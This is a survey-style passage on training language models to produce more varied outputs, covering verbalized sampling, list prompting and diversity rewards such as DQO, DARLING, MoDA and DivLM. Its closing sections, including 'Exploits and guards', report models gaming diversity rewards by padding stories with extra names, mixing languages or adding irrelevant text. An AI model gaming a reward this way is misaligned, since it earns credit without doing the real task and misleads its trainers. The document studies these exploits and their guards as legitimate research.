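Raising the temperature could not have fixed this. On some targets the log-odds between the top two options exceeded 14, so a 70/30 split between them would require a temperature of about 17, and the API allows at most 2. Five model families besides GPT-4o, which is an old model, also produced certain numbers disproportionately often. The problem also occurs in tasks other than picking random numbers. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for a travel destination produced only two different destinations, while one request for a whole distribution produced 35.

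Independent samples can also share one score. *Poly-EPO* (2026) uses "set reinforcement learning", in which a reward function scores all the samples together and each sample gets equal credit. Such a reward can favour variety, but if five samples in a set propose a congestion charge and only one proposes a bus lane, all six get the same credit.

### Lists in one response

In a list, each label follows the earlier ones in the same output, so the model can avoid repeating them. *The Road Less Traveled* (2025) asked a model for different paths in a simple task. Separate requests levelled off at 11 distinct paths, while lists of five or ten included paths that those requests had missed. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a model that gave one answer per output settled on only one of 20 correct answers, while a model that wrote 16 answers per output kept more of them.

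Asking for all the answers in one list produces more distinct answers, but their average quality is lower. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 answers per question from 18 open models. For a model picked at random, asking for one answer at a time gave 13.7 distinct answers with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10, while asking for all possible answers at once gave 27.8 with an average quality of 3.7. On another set of questions, answers in lists were about a third as long as answers requested one at a time. Labels are already short and may lose less, but a label that shrinks from "give buses their own lanes" to "public transport" becomes vaguer. Asking for a list also does nothing to prevent vague labels.

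Credit is harder to assign when the model writes the labels as one list than when it samples them separately. Plain GRPO gives the whole list one advantage, so a vague label such as "a creative approach" in the middle of a strong list becomes more probable along with the other labels. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) scores a list by how many correct answers it contains and adds a reward for keeping the answers distinct.

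Summing the scores of the labels in a list can reward repetition. If a list has two congestion charges that score 0.9 each and a bus lane that scores 0.3, the sum is 2.1, which counts one idea twice. Deleting the duplicate before summing gives 1.2. The maximum is 0.9 with or without the duplicate, but it gives no credit for the bus lane. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) discusses both kinds of reward and deletes duplicates during training. It counts answers as duplicates if they have identical scores or, in a maze, identical moves. Finding duplicate labels would instead require a judge of meaning. Another option is to score each label by its own responses and apply the resulting advantage only to that label's tokens.

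### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling prompts the model for a list of items with their probabilities, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, which is one particular joke when the prompt requests a joke, but a varied set when it requests a distribution.

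They trace the collapse partly to the people who rate training data. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference typicality bias and model a rater's reward as

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where r_true is the response's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise. The probability that a base model gives to the text serves as the measure of familiarity. With this reward, the optimum under a KL penalty becomes

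$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1 + \alpha/\beta} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Any α above zero sharpens the reference model's preferences. In the traffic example, the reference model favours congestion charges over bus lanes by 6 to 1, although the two ideas are equally good. An unbiased reward does not change those odds. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the odds become 36 to 1.

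To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another (both ± 0.07). This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence of a bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful.

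The main experiments measured full poems, stories and jokes. They used 30 samples per prompt, and the list methods generated five per call. In the table, the first number is the average embedding distance as a percentage, and the number in brackets is people's average rating, from 1 to 4, of how much two outputs differed.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 11.4 (1.90) | 22.2 (2.74) | 30.0 (1.83) |
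| "Another one", turn by turn | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Plain list | 18.3 (2.07) | 29.6 (2.76) | 58.8 (2.93) |
| List with probabilities | 21.9 (2.39) | 34.7 (3.06) | 62.5 (3.01) |

Measured by embedding distance, a plain list already gives 59% of the gain for stories and 89% for jokes. But people found the plain list's stories hardly more varied than single responses. Adding probabilities seems to help with stories and poems, but in Jang and colleagues' tests a list of examples matched the target distribution as well as stated probabilities did. It is therefore unclear whether the probabilities matter, but trying a list with and without them takes almost no effort.

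Verbalized sampling increased variety 1.5 to 2 times as much in larger models as in smaller ones, and larger models lost less quality. Asking for responses with a probability below a threshold such as 0.1 increased variety further. The method also preserved variety through later stages of training. When a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model wrote poems as single responses, their variety fell from 20.8 after imitation training to 10.8 after preference training. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30, compared with 45.4 for the base model.

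### Labels drawn one after another

In the table, showing the model its earlier labels in separate turns always scores lower than showing them in a plain list, although it might be expected to prevent repetition at least as well. *PopGen* (2026), which generates strategies for agents in games, also found that conversation history raised quality but lowered diversity, because later ideas stayed close to the themes of earlier turns. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), searches that built on earlier attempts often scored higher than parallel ones, but their candidates were less varied and became more alike as the search went on.

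A possible reason is that text about congestion charges makes related ideas more probable even when the prompt asks for something new. Assigning credit is also difficult. The fifth label in one sequence follows different labels from the fifth in another, so a GRPO group would compare labels written in different contexts. Comparing whole sequences avoids this, but then the labels in a sequence share credit, as they do in a list. The eight calls also have to run one after another.

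### Fixed menus and numbered codes

When labels come from a menu, the designer decides how varied they are. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, needed sentences rewritten in particular styles, but asking for one rewrite at a time kept producing the same opening phrase. To fix this, the study asked for six rewrites in one call and assigned each a different framing from a menu.

A menu used for every prompt tends to contain general labels, such as "change the price" or "change the rules". These fit both bakery sales prompts and traffic prompts, so they would fail a test for reuse across prompts, but they can still change the response and pass a test of recoverability. Good dimensions for a menu are also hard to find. *PopGen* tried SimpleStrat, which divides the possible answers along chosen dimensions, and found that it did poorly on agent strategies for this reason.

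Each fixed label may also produce the same answer every time. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o survey questions together with personas, and for 57% of the persona-question pairs, all 50 calls gave the same answer. With a fixed menu of labels, there is no label generator to train. Huang and colleagues found with their coach-written strategies that varied labels alone don't stop the response model's answers from narrowing.

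Numbered codes avoid the wording problem altogether, but they may come to differ only in language or style, as some did in UpSkill.

### Strategy-guided exploration

Szot and colleagues keep independent samples and make them more varied by having the agent write a strategy before every action and drawing that strategy at a higher temperature than the rest of the output (1.2 against 0.7 in three of four environments). A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. If the first word of a label decides between congestion charges and bus lanes at odds of 6 to 1, a temperature of 1.2 lowers the odds to about 4.5 to 1, and 0.7 raises them to about 13 to 1. This makes the choice of idea more random while keeping the actions reliable. It helps little when the model has badly collapsed, because odds of 600 to 1 only fall to about 207 to 1.

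The other technique, used only in training, is reflection. In a quarter of cases, the prompt includes a strategy that failed on the same task earlier in training and asks for a new one that corrects or avoids it. Some of the other prompts include a successful strategy as inspiration. Prompts with a successful strategy are less common than those with a failed one in three of the four environments and more common in the fourth. Reflection steers the model away from failed ideas, but it doesn't discourage the model from repeating a concept that keeps succeeding and may even lead the model to copy it.

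The table gives success rates on unseen tasks for a single attempt.

| Environment | Untrained | GRPO | Strategy-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard coding problems | 13.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| Operating a phone | 16.7 | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| Household tasks in simulation | 42.6 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
| Using apps through code | 47.8 | 49.3 | 66.6 |

The GRPO agents also wrote strategies, so the gain comes from the temperatures and the reflection. Asking for a strategy made little difference by itself. On the coding problems used for training, the untrained model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts, while the strategy-guided model solved 73% in a single attempt, so it had learned to solve problems that the untrained model practically never did.

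Szot and colleagues ran the ablations on 144 coding problems that the smaller of their two text models had never solved in 256 attempts. Using either temperature alone for the whole output worked worse than mixing the two. Removing the failed strategies from reflection hurt performance more than removing the successful ones. A model with 0.6 billion parameters barely benefited, probably because it could not write or follow useful strategies. The method also requires extra computation to generate a strategy at every step.

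Szot and colleagues measured variety by counting the different sets of tests that the programs failed, and their method produced more of these sets than GRPO. They did not count the concepts among the strategies. Their own example suggests that they should have, because it presents two strategies for one coding problem as different approaches when both propose a binary search combined with a sliding window.

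### Training on different strategies first

The remaining methods change the model before reinforcement learning starts. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026), a model lists several approaches to a problem and then writes a full solution for each, as if it had thought of the approach itself. The model then trains on these solutions without the list. The approaches come either from verbalized sampling or from GROOT, in which the model draws a tree of decisions and picks different paths through it, so any two approaches from GROOT differ in at least one decision.

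The experiments used Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. The table shows the share of such problems solved within 64 attempts, averaged over two benchmarks outside the training data. A dash marks a model without a comparable result after reinforcement learning.

| Training solutions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 11.4 |
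| Correct, from 4 independent samples | 5.2 | 10.9 |
| Correct, from 64 independent samples at temperature 1.5 | 7.9 | – |
| Correct, from 4 GROOT approaches | 15.5 | 18.0 |
| Wrong, from 4 GROOT approaches | 12.8 | – |
| Correct, from 4 verbalized approaches | 17.5 | 16.0 |
| Wrong, from 4 verbalized approaches | 14.8 | – |

Training on varied wrong solutions worked better than training on uniform correct ones. Varied correct solutions worked best, so correctness still helps. A program that fails a test can still follow a sensible approach, so the model may learn from it which approaches to try. The number of solved problems doesn't explain why varied wrong solutions beat uniform correct ones, because the 64 high-temperature samples solved 379 training problems and the four GROOT samples only 155. The amount of data might explain part of the difference, since such hard problems yield far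 more wrong solutions than correct ones.

A second task supports this caution. The model planned roughly the next 200 words of a novel, and a plan scored well if it made the real text easier to predict. Such plans are close to labels. Gurung and colleagues matched the training set sizes for this task, and the advantage of bad but varied plans over good independent ones shrank. Within eight attempts, the model produced a plan with an improvement above 10% for 7.5% of passages after training on the bad plans, 6.8% after training on the good independent ones, and 10.6% after training on good GROOT plans. After reinforcement learning, the GROOT model reached 18.8%, compared with 5.5% for verbalized sampling and 4.8% for independent samples.

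Training on varied solutions from the small model also worked better than training on independent solutions from a teacher with 235 billion parameters. In a comparison with a longer output limit, the teacher's solutions led to a score of 13.4% on the programming benchmarks, compared with 20.1% for the small model's solutions drawn with GROOT and 22.8% for those drawn with verbalized sampling. With a different 4-billion-parameter model, Nemotron, reinforcement learning reached about the same final level from every starting point, but it got there faster after training on varied data. All these results measure success, not how many approaches the trained model uses.

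### Keeping annotations from pretraining

Springer and colleagues train the model to generate labels during pretraining. They split ordinary documents into chunks and put tags before each chunk, such as its topic, location and people. From these documents, the model learns to predict a wide range of tags. During the later imitation training, each example holds a prompt, tags and a response, but the loss excludes the tags. The model therefore learns to write a good response under given tags, but isn't directly trained to prefer the narrower range of tags in the new data.

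A judge model then labelled attributes of the finished stories, and the entropy of those labels measured variety. For models with 2.5 billion parameters, entropy was 8.56 for the ordinary base model, 6.88 after standard imitation training and 8.30 with annotations. Annotations thus recovered about 85% of the entropy lost in standard training, while average scores on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed level (62.3 and 62.4). If the annotated model skipped its tags when writing, entropy dropped to 7.01, so the variety comes through the tags. Restricting the topics in the later training data narrowed an ordinary model's stories much more than the annotated model's.

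The method takes a lot of compute because the tags have to be added during pretraining; adding them only afterward recovered little of the variety. It also hasn't been tested with a reward. Reinforcement learning could leave out the tag tokens in the same way, but the model would then never learn which labels lead to better responses.

### Tokens that open different lines of reasoning

*Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (Jia, Wang and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) uses imitation to give numbered tags distinct meanings. The model reads one of six tags before it starts to reason, and each training question comes with four different solutions from stronger models.

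The naive method pairs solutions with tags at random. Across many questions, every tag then appears with the same mixture of solutions, so

$$p(\text{solution} \mid \text{question}, \text{tag } i) = p(\text{solution} \mid \text{question})$$

for every i. Imitation training fits these probabilities, and it fits them best when the model ignores the tag.

Jia and colleagues pair solutions with tags using small differences in the model's own losses. At each step they calculate the loss of every solution under every tag, find the pairing with the lowest total loss in which no two solutions share a tag, and train only on those pairs. Suppose solution A has a loss of 1.00 under tag 1 and 1.06 under tag 2, and solution B has 1.03 and 1.05. Both fit tag 1 better, but only one can have it. Giving A tag 1 and B tag 2 gives a total loss of 2.05, and the reverse gives 2.09, so they train on the first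 pairing. This lowers its two losses and makes the same pairing more likely next time, until the tags specialise.

With random pairing, all six tags gave about 55% accuracy on AIME 2025 and solutions of similar length. With the best pairing, four tags reached at least 59% and the lengths differed clearly. A majority vote over six solutions, one per tag, was right 73.9% of the time, compared with 67.6% with random pairing in the same procedure and 70.0% with ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions. But differences in length don't prove differences in method. When the solutions always came from the same four sources, one tag became associated with DeepSeek's R1 and another with Google's Gemini, so a tag may partly encode a teacher's style.

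Jia and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the tag alone. They computed the advantage from the full solution but applied the update only to the tag's token, which leaves the learned lines of reasoning mostly unchanged. The vote's score rose to 78.5%. A team could treat a worded label the same way by restricting the update to the label's tokens, but training would still push the model towards whichever label scores best on each prompt. The vote over six tags avoids that problem only because it uses every tag once, regardless of how probable the model makes each one.

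## Rewarding labels for being different

Unlike plain GRPO, a diversity reward compares the meanings of the labels in a group, so a label can earn more by expressing an idea that the others lack. The designer has to choose how to measure difference and how to combine it with quality. Researchers built and tested most of the rewards below on full responses, but the formulas also work on labels.

### Distances, neighbours and clusters

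Let d_ij be the distance between labels i and j, G the size of the group, and n_i the number of labels in label i's concept cluster, including itself. Three simple measures are the mean distance to the rest of the group, the distance to the nearest neighbour, and the share of the other labels that lie outside the label's own cluster:

$$D_{\text{mean}}(i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d_{ij}, \qquad D_{\text{near}}(i) = \min_{j \neq i} d_{ij}, \qquad D_{\text{cluster}}(i) = \frac{G - n_i}{G-1}$$

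Suppose a generator writes four labels for the traffic prompt. A and B express the same idea, so the distance between them is 0, and every other pair is 0.8 apart. The last three columns show each label's quality multiplied by the measure, with the measure in brackets.

| Label | Quality | Mean distance | Cluster share | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Charge drivers to enter the centre | 0.9 | 0.48 (0.53) | 0.60 (0.67) | 0 (0) |
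| B. A levy on cars that enter downtown | 0.9 | 0.48 (0.53) | 0.60 (0.67) | 0 (0) |
| C. Stagger school start times | 0.6 | 0.48 (0.80) | 0.60 (1.00) | 0.48 (0.80) |
| D. Give buses their own lanes | 0.8 | 0.64 (0.80) | 0.80 (1.00) | 0.64 (0.80) |

Under mean distance and cluster share, both copies of the best idea score the same as the weakest idea. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean, so A, B and C become less probable and D becomes more probable. The penalty for duplication also shrinks as the group grows. In a group of eight with one duplicated pair, each copy still has a cluster share of 6/7, or 0.86.

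Nearest-neighbour distance is the only one of the three that gives duplicates zero in a group of any size. It therefore strongly deters duplication, but it also lowers the probability of both copies of the best idea. This corrects itself over many groups, because once the generator proposes the congestion charge only once per group, that label earns 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, more than any other. In practice, two wordings of one idea will have slightly different embeddings, so a generator can still get a small reward by rewording a duplicate.

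### Measuring the volume of a group

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), which uses the determinant of a similarity matrix to score a whole group of outputs at once. The matrix contains the similarity between every pair of outputs, and its determinant is the squared volume of the shape that their embeddings span. For two outputs with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0.96 at a similarity of 0.2 and 0.19 at 0.9. If any two outputs in a group are identical, the matrix has two identical rows and its determinant is zero.

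The basic objective adds α log det(L) to the sum of the quality rewards. But a single duplicated pair makes the logarithm minus infinity, so Chen and colleagues add the identity matrix I to L. To give each output its own credit, they compare the determinant with and without that output:

$$D_{\det}(i) = \log \frac{\det(L + I)}{\det(L_{-i} + I)}$$

Here L₋ᵢ is the matrix without output i. If similarity is 1 minus distance, the duplicates A and B each score 0.40, and C and D each score 0.67. The identity matrix stabilises training but weakens the penalty, since a perfect duplicate still scores about 60% as much as a new idea.

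Reducing that stabilising term risks lowering quality. When Chen and colleagues cut its weight from 1 to 0.1 in an experiment on full responses to instructions, the share of unique four-word sequences rose from 69% to 96%, but the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

*Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) uses the ratio of determinants without the logarithm and adds only 0.0001 times the identity matrix. With the similarities in the traffic example, each duplicate would score about 0.0002 and each new idea about 0.93. However, three redundant exact copies in a group push the determinant below the method's numerical limit, so the method uses mean dissimilarity instead, which is less strict, for the most repetitive groups.

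One of DQO's tests is close to a test of labels. The model had to recommend a city to visit and give a short reason. Chen and colleagues drew 100 recommendations from each trained model. The last column uses the effective-number formula from the measurement section.

| Reward | Cities named | Most frequent answers | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only (GRPO) | 2 | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
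| Quality plus mean distance | 4 | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37 | 3.0 |
| Quality plus determinant | 11 | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19 | 4.6 |

Rewarding mean distance can favour two distant ideas over a more varied set. With this reward, two cities made up 85% of the answers. Rewarding the determinant worked better and produced 11 cities, but seven of them appeared only once.

The results on full responses were more modest. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, DQO solved 91.2% of problems within ten attempts, against 87.9% for GRPO, and their single-attempt accuracy was about the same (76.3% and 76.8%). A competing method that rewards entropy did slightly better on both measures but lowered quality on instruction-following. The four diversity measures in the main comparison all count shared words, so they are weak evidence about the variety of ideas. Lee and colleagues found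 that DQO did not preserve more solution approaches than GRPO.

### DARLING and the share of other ideas

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed DARLING, which multiplies the quality score by the cluster share. They multiplied the two scores because their scales differ, and adding them can let one dominate. They also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation to avoid magnifying noise.

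They trained two Llama models on 10,000 chat prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The table shows how often a judge preferred each model's full responses on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, and how many distinct responses each model gave on NoveltyBench.

| Training | Win rate, 8B | Distinct, 8B | Win rate, 70B | Distinct, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
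| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| GRPO with extra reward for unlikely responses | 45.6% | 3.53 | 69.5% | 3.15 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

GRPO cut the smaller model's distinct responses by more than half, while DARLING kept them at the original level and improved quality further. The figures probably overstate DARLING's diversity, because NoveltyBench counts distinct responses with a classifier, and Li and colleagues trained their reward classifier on the same human annotations.

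One example from Li and colleagues shows how a classifier of full responses can miss a repeated idea. A user asks for one shop to buy a leather wallet from and says no reasoning is needed. The untrained model answers "Amazon" four times. The DARLING model names Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with several lines of reasons that the user did not want. They describe the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, but for a label generator the two answers would be one concept.

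### Extra weight for rare strategies

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, leave the quality reward alone and change the advantage. A judge model reads all the solutions to a problem and groups them by high-level strategy. Each solution's ordinary GRPO advantage is then divided by a power of its cluster's size:

$$A_i' = \frac{A_i}{n_i^{\alpha}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Suppose that of eight solutions, five are correct and share a strategy, one is correct and uses a different strategy, and two are wrong. Every correct solution has an ordinary advantage of 0.58. With α = 1, the advantage falls to 0.12 for each of the five and stays at 0.58 for the rare one, so both strategies have the same total advantage.

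The formula gives no incentive for variety when every solution in the group is correct, because all the advantages are then zero. DARLING avoids this by changing the rewards before GRPO compares them. Dividing by cluster size also means that a wrong solution in a cluster of four gets a quarter of the penalty that a wrong solution with a unique strategy gets, so the formula as written discourages a model from trying new strategies that might fail. The paper's diagram shows the opposite, with the lowest advantage for solutions that are wrong and common.

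With graded scores, as in the traffic example, label C would not benefit from being different. Its quality is below the group's average, so its advantage is negative, and its cluster size of 1 does not reduce the penalty. The method therefore suits tasks with a yes-or-no check better than essays or stories.

Hu and colleagues measured full solutions by the area under the pass@k curve, which averages the success rate over different numbers of attempts. With Qwen2.5-7B and up to 64 attempts on AIME problems, the area was 0.131 before training, 0.116 after GRPO and 0.160 with the rare-strategy weight. With up to 256 attempts on mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the method scored higher than GRPO (0.291 against 0.273) but matched the untrained model.

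They also compared solutions to 20 AIME problems with lists of methods people had used. In 32 attempts, the trained model covered more of the known methods than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five, compared with two before training. This comparison is direct evidence about strategies, but it did not include a model trained with plain GRPO. When Lee and colleagues rewarded small clusters in a similar way, a second judge found fewer approaches than after GRPO.

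### Adding, multiplying or gating

How a reward combines quality and difference matters most when an output is unusual because it is bad. Suppose we add a fifth label, E, to the four traffic labels. E is a string of random words with a quality of 0.05 and a distance of 0.9 from every other label. The table shows several ways to combine quality with nearest-neighbour distance. The gate gives the diversity reward only to labels with a quality of at least 0.5.

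| Label | Add, weight 1 | Add, weight 10 | Multiply | Gate, weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (duplicates) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| C | 1.40 | 8.60 | 0.48 | 8.60 |
| D | 1.60 | 8.80 | 0.64 | 8.80 |
| E (random words) | 0.95 | 9.05 | 0.045 | 0.05 |

Adding distance to quality works only if the weight on distance is right. At a weight of 1, the random words earn more than the two good duplicates, and at 10 they earn the most. Multiplying quality by distance keeps E's reward low, but the duplicates still earn less than E because their distance is zero. Multiplication also requires nonnegative quality scores. If a bad label scores −1, a larger distance makes its reward worse, so repeating other labels becomes safer.

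Only the gate ranks label E last, but it makes the reward jump suddenly at the threshold. If a grader scores label C at 0.49 instead of 0.51, C loses a diversity reward of 8, so small grading errors near the threshold can change the reward a lot.

#### MoDA

MoDA, from *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), combines a gate with nearest-neighbour distance. The model receives one of six instructions, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", and writes one response under each. As with UpSkill's numbered codes, the roles have no description, and training has to give them one. The reward for a response is

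$$r_i = \lambda_q\, r_{\text{qual}}(i) + \lambda_d\, g(i)\, D_{\text{near}}(i) + \text{penalties}$$

where g is 1 if the response passes the gate and 0 if it does not, and D_near uses half the cosine distance. The penalties cover excessive length, a language that does not match the prompt, and faults of format such as mentioning the role.

The gate adapts to each prompt. Before training, a reward model scores five responses from the frozen starting model, and the threshold is

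$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s})$$

If the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 3. A response can therefore pass with a score below the starting model's average of 4. The quality reward rises smoothly with the score but levels off well above and well below the threshold. The diversity weight is 100, so once a response passes, each extra 0.01 of distance adds one point to its reward.

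When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the MoDA model gave 40 distinct shades, compared with 18 from its starting model, Qwen3-8B. These answers are about as short as labels, but the comparison covers only one prompt.

On full responses to open-ended chat prompts, the mean embedding distance rose from 0.132 to 0.482. A separate classifier of whether two responses differ in meaning showed a smaller gain, from 0.400 to 0.472. Accuracy on seven standard benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. The paper uses this accuracy to measure quality for the chat prompts, but the benchmarks are different tasks, which the model answered without roles, so the accuracy does not show how good the varied chat responses were.

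The quality problem is more visible when the model's optional reasoning stage is switched on. Distance reached 0.909 on chat prompts. On NoveltyBench, where a grader did score the varied responses, distance rose from 0.258 to 0.800 and quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

A set of shorter training runs tested the gate itself:

| Training | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Mean distance |
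|---|---|---|---|
| None, with role instructions | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality reward only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity reward only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Sum of both, weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Sum of both, weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Gate, one role | 69.0% | 69.9% | 0.239 |
| Gate, six roles (MoDA) | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

Without the gate, weights of 10 and 100 both nearly destroyed accuracy when the model used its roles. With the gate, a weight of 100 was safe. The runs also suggest that the reward matters more than the numbered roles, because training with one role gave nearly the same distance as training with six.

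#### Which outputs to compare

MoDA measures distance to every response in the group, even those that fail the gate. A badly written copy of a good label would therefore lie close to the good one and take away its diversity reward. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by discarding failed responses before measuring distance. Its model rewrites worked solutions for later training, and a rewrite passes only if its answer is correct and its reasoning is valid. Each passing rewrite receives a reward equal to the amount by which it raises the mean pairwise distance of the passing set, or zero if it lowers that distance.

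The mean pairwise distance between the original four traffic labels is 0.67. Removing A raises it to 0.80 and removing C lowers it to 0.53, so A and B earn nothing and C and D earn 0.13 each. Even four different labels would earn no diversity reward if they were all equally far apart, because removing any one would leave the mean unchanged.

### Rewarding variety in a story's attributes

A single distance between two stories doesn't show how they differ. They may be far apart because one is a comedy, is set in Baghdad or has shorter sentences. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (October 2026), Solati Dehkordi and Lampos reward variety in four attributes that they chose in advance: genre (nine categories), tone (humorous, somber or neutral), style (description, action or dialogue) and named entities, such as characters. Their outputs were full stories of about 480 words,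 but a label generator for fiction would propose much the same attributes.

The DivLM method samples ten stories per prompt. A judge model checks whether each story follows the prompt, is complete and contains no remarks to the user. The quality score is the average of these three checks. A story that passes at least two checks gets the diversity reward added to its quality score, and an incoherent or malformed story scores −1.

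#### Quotas for genre, tone and style

For the three attributes with fixed categories, the reward is highest when the group is spread evenly across the categories. With ten stories and three tones, the ideal split is 4, 3 and 3. The first version of the reward scored each story only on how close the number of stories with its tone was to 3 or 4. In a group split 4-4-2, stories in the two common tones would score 1 and those in the rare tone 0.83, so GRPO would make the rare tone rarer.

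Solati Dehkordi and Lampos added a penalty when too many categories have the higher count. In the same group, stories in the common tones now score 0.67 and those in the rare tone still score 0.83, so the update favours the rare tone. On test prompts, the version with the penalty scored 1.92 out of 3 across genre, tone and style, and the version without it scored 1.71. A third version, which measured the distance from the exact average of 3.33, scored 1.63. It also favours the common tones in a 4-4-2 group.

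Even the final reward cannot train the model to use a category that never appears. If five stories are sombre, five are neutral and none is humorous, all ten get the same tone reward, so comparing them within the group does not push the model towards humour. The quotas also do not depend on the prompt, though a request for a ghost story may leave little room for nine genres. The share of stories that followed the prompt fell from 99.7% to 98.1%.

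#### Names

Names have no fixed list of categories, so the fourth reward lowers a story's score when its names also appear in other stories:

$$R_{\text{names}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{\nu \in Q} \frac{g(\nu) - 1}{G - 1}\right)^{5}$$

Q is the set of names in the story, and g(ν) is the number of stories in the group that contain name ν. Suppose a story has two characters, Elias and Tomasz. Elias appears in four of the ten stories, and Tomasz appears only in this one. The average in the brackets is (3/9 + 0)/2 = 0.17, and the reward is 0.83⁵, or 0.40. If the model adds eight names that no other story uses, the average falls to 0.03 and the reward rises to 0.84, although Elias is still in the story.

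The model learned this trick. The average number of unique names per group rose from 28 in the original model to 62. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos tried three repairs:

| Version of the name reward | Unique names per group | Repeated names per group |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 28 | 4.7 |
| Average over all names, as above | 62 | 2.8 |
| Same, with a penalty for unusual numbers of names | 49 | 2.4 |
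| Sum over repeated names, no average | 21 | 2.1 |
| Average with a cap on the number of names | 26 | 1.5 |

The version without an average had the opposite fault: the model wrote fewer names. A new name could never raise the reward, but it could lower it if another story used the same name. The version that worked best capped the formula's divisor at the typical number of names in the original model's stories. With a cap of two, the eight extra names in the example would leave the reward at 0.40.

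Training also shortened the stories. With two versions of a length penalty, they still averaged 366 and 410 words, versus 481 for the original model. A penalty proportional to the missing length brought the average to 484.

#### What readers thought

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. DDPO is a form of preference training that gives extra weight to stories whose embeddings differ. Readers rated sets of five stories on a scale of 1 to 5.

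| Model | Quality | Attribute variety | Embedding distance | Readers: quality | Readers: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.922 | 0.378 | 0.125 | – | – |
| DQO | 0.983 | 0.380 | 0.135 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| DDPO | 0.534 | 0.638 | 0.236 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| DivLM with embedding distance as the reward | 0.959 | 0.486 | 0.230 | – | – |
| DivLM | 0.990 | 0.705 | 0.226 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

DDPO had the highest embedding distance, but fewer than 2% of its stories were complete, and readers found them much less varied than DivLM's. Directly rewarding embedding distance produced almost the same distance as rewarding attributes, but made the style of the stories less varied than the original model's. Because DivLM optimises attribute variety, the readers' ratings are better evidence than that measure. The ratings covered 30 prompts and did not include the original model.

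Part of the gain came before reinforcement learning. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos first trained the base model on 18 million tokens of fiction and then restored part of its ability to follow instructions. This preparation alone raised attribute variety from 0.378 to 0.570. When they skipped it and applied the same reward to the original model, variety reached only 0.447, because that model already produced a narrower range of outputs for the reward to reinforce.

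### Exploits and guards

The inflated cast lists are one of several ways in which models have earned a diversity reward without new ideas.

| Exploit | Where it appeared | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing languages | MoDA | Penalty for a language that differs from the prompt's |
| Irrelevant text after a correct answer | DQO on mathematics | Quality score for the whole response |
| Needless opening phrases | MoDA | Length limit and a grader that values brevity |
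| Extra names | DivLM | Cap on the names that count |
| Incoherent text | MoDA without its gate | Quality gate |

A guard may need to be stronger for some models than for others. MoDA's language penalty worked at a low weight with Qwen and Llama, but GLM-4-9B mixed languages so badly that MoDA's developers raised the weight at least a hundredfold. GLM-4-9B also learned to open its answers with phrases such as "As a model...", which its reward model did not penalise. Removing these phrases afterwards raised its NoveltyBench quality score from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the untrained model's 4.14.

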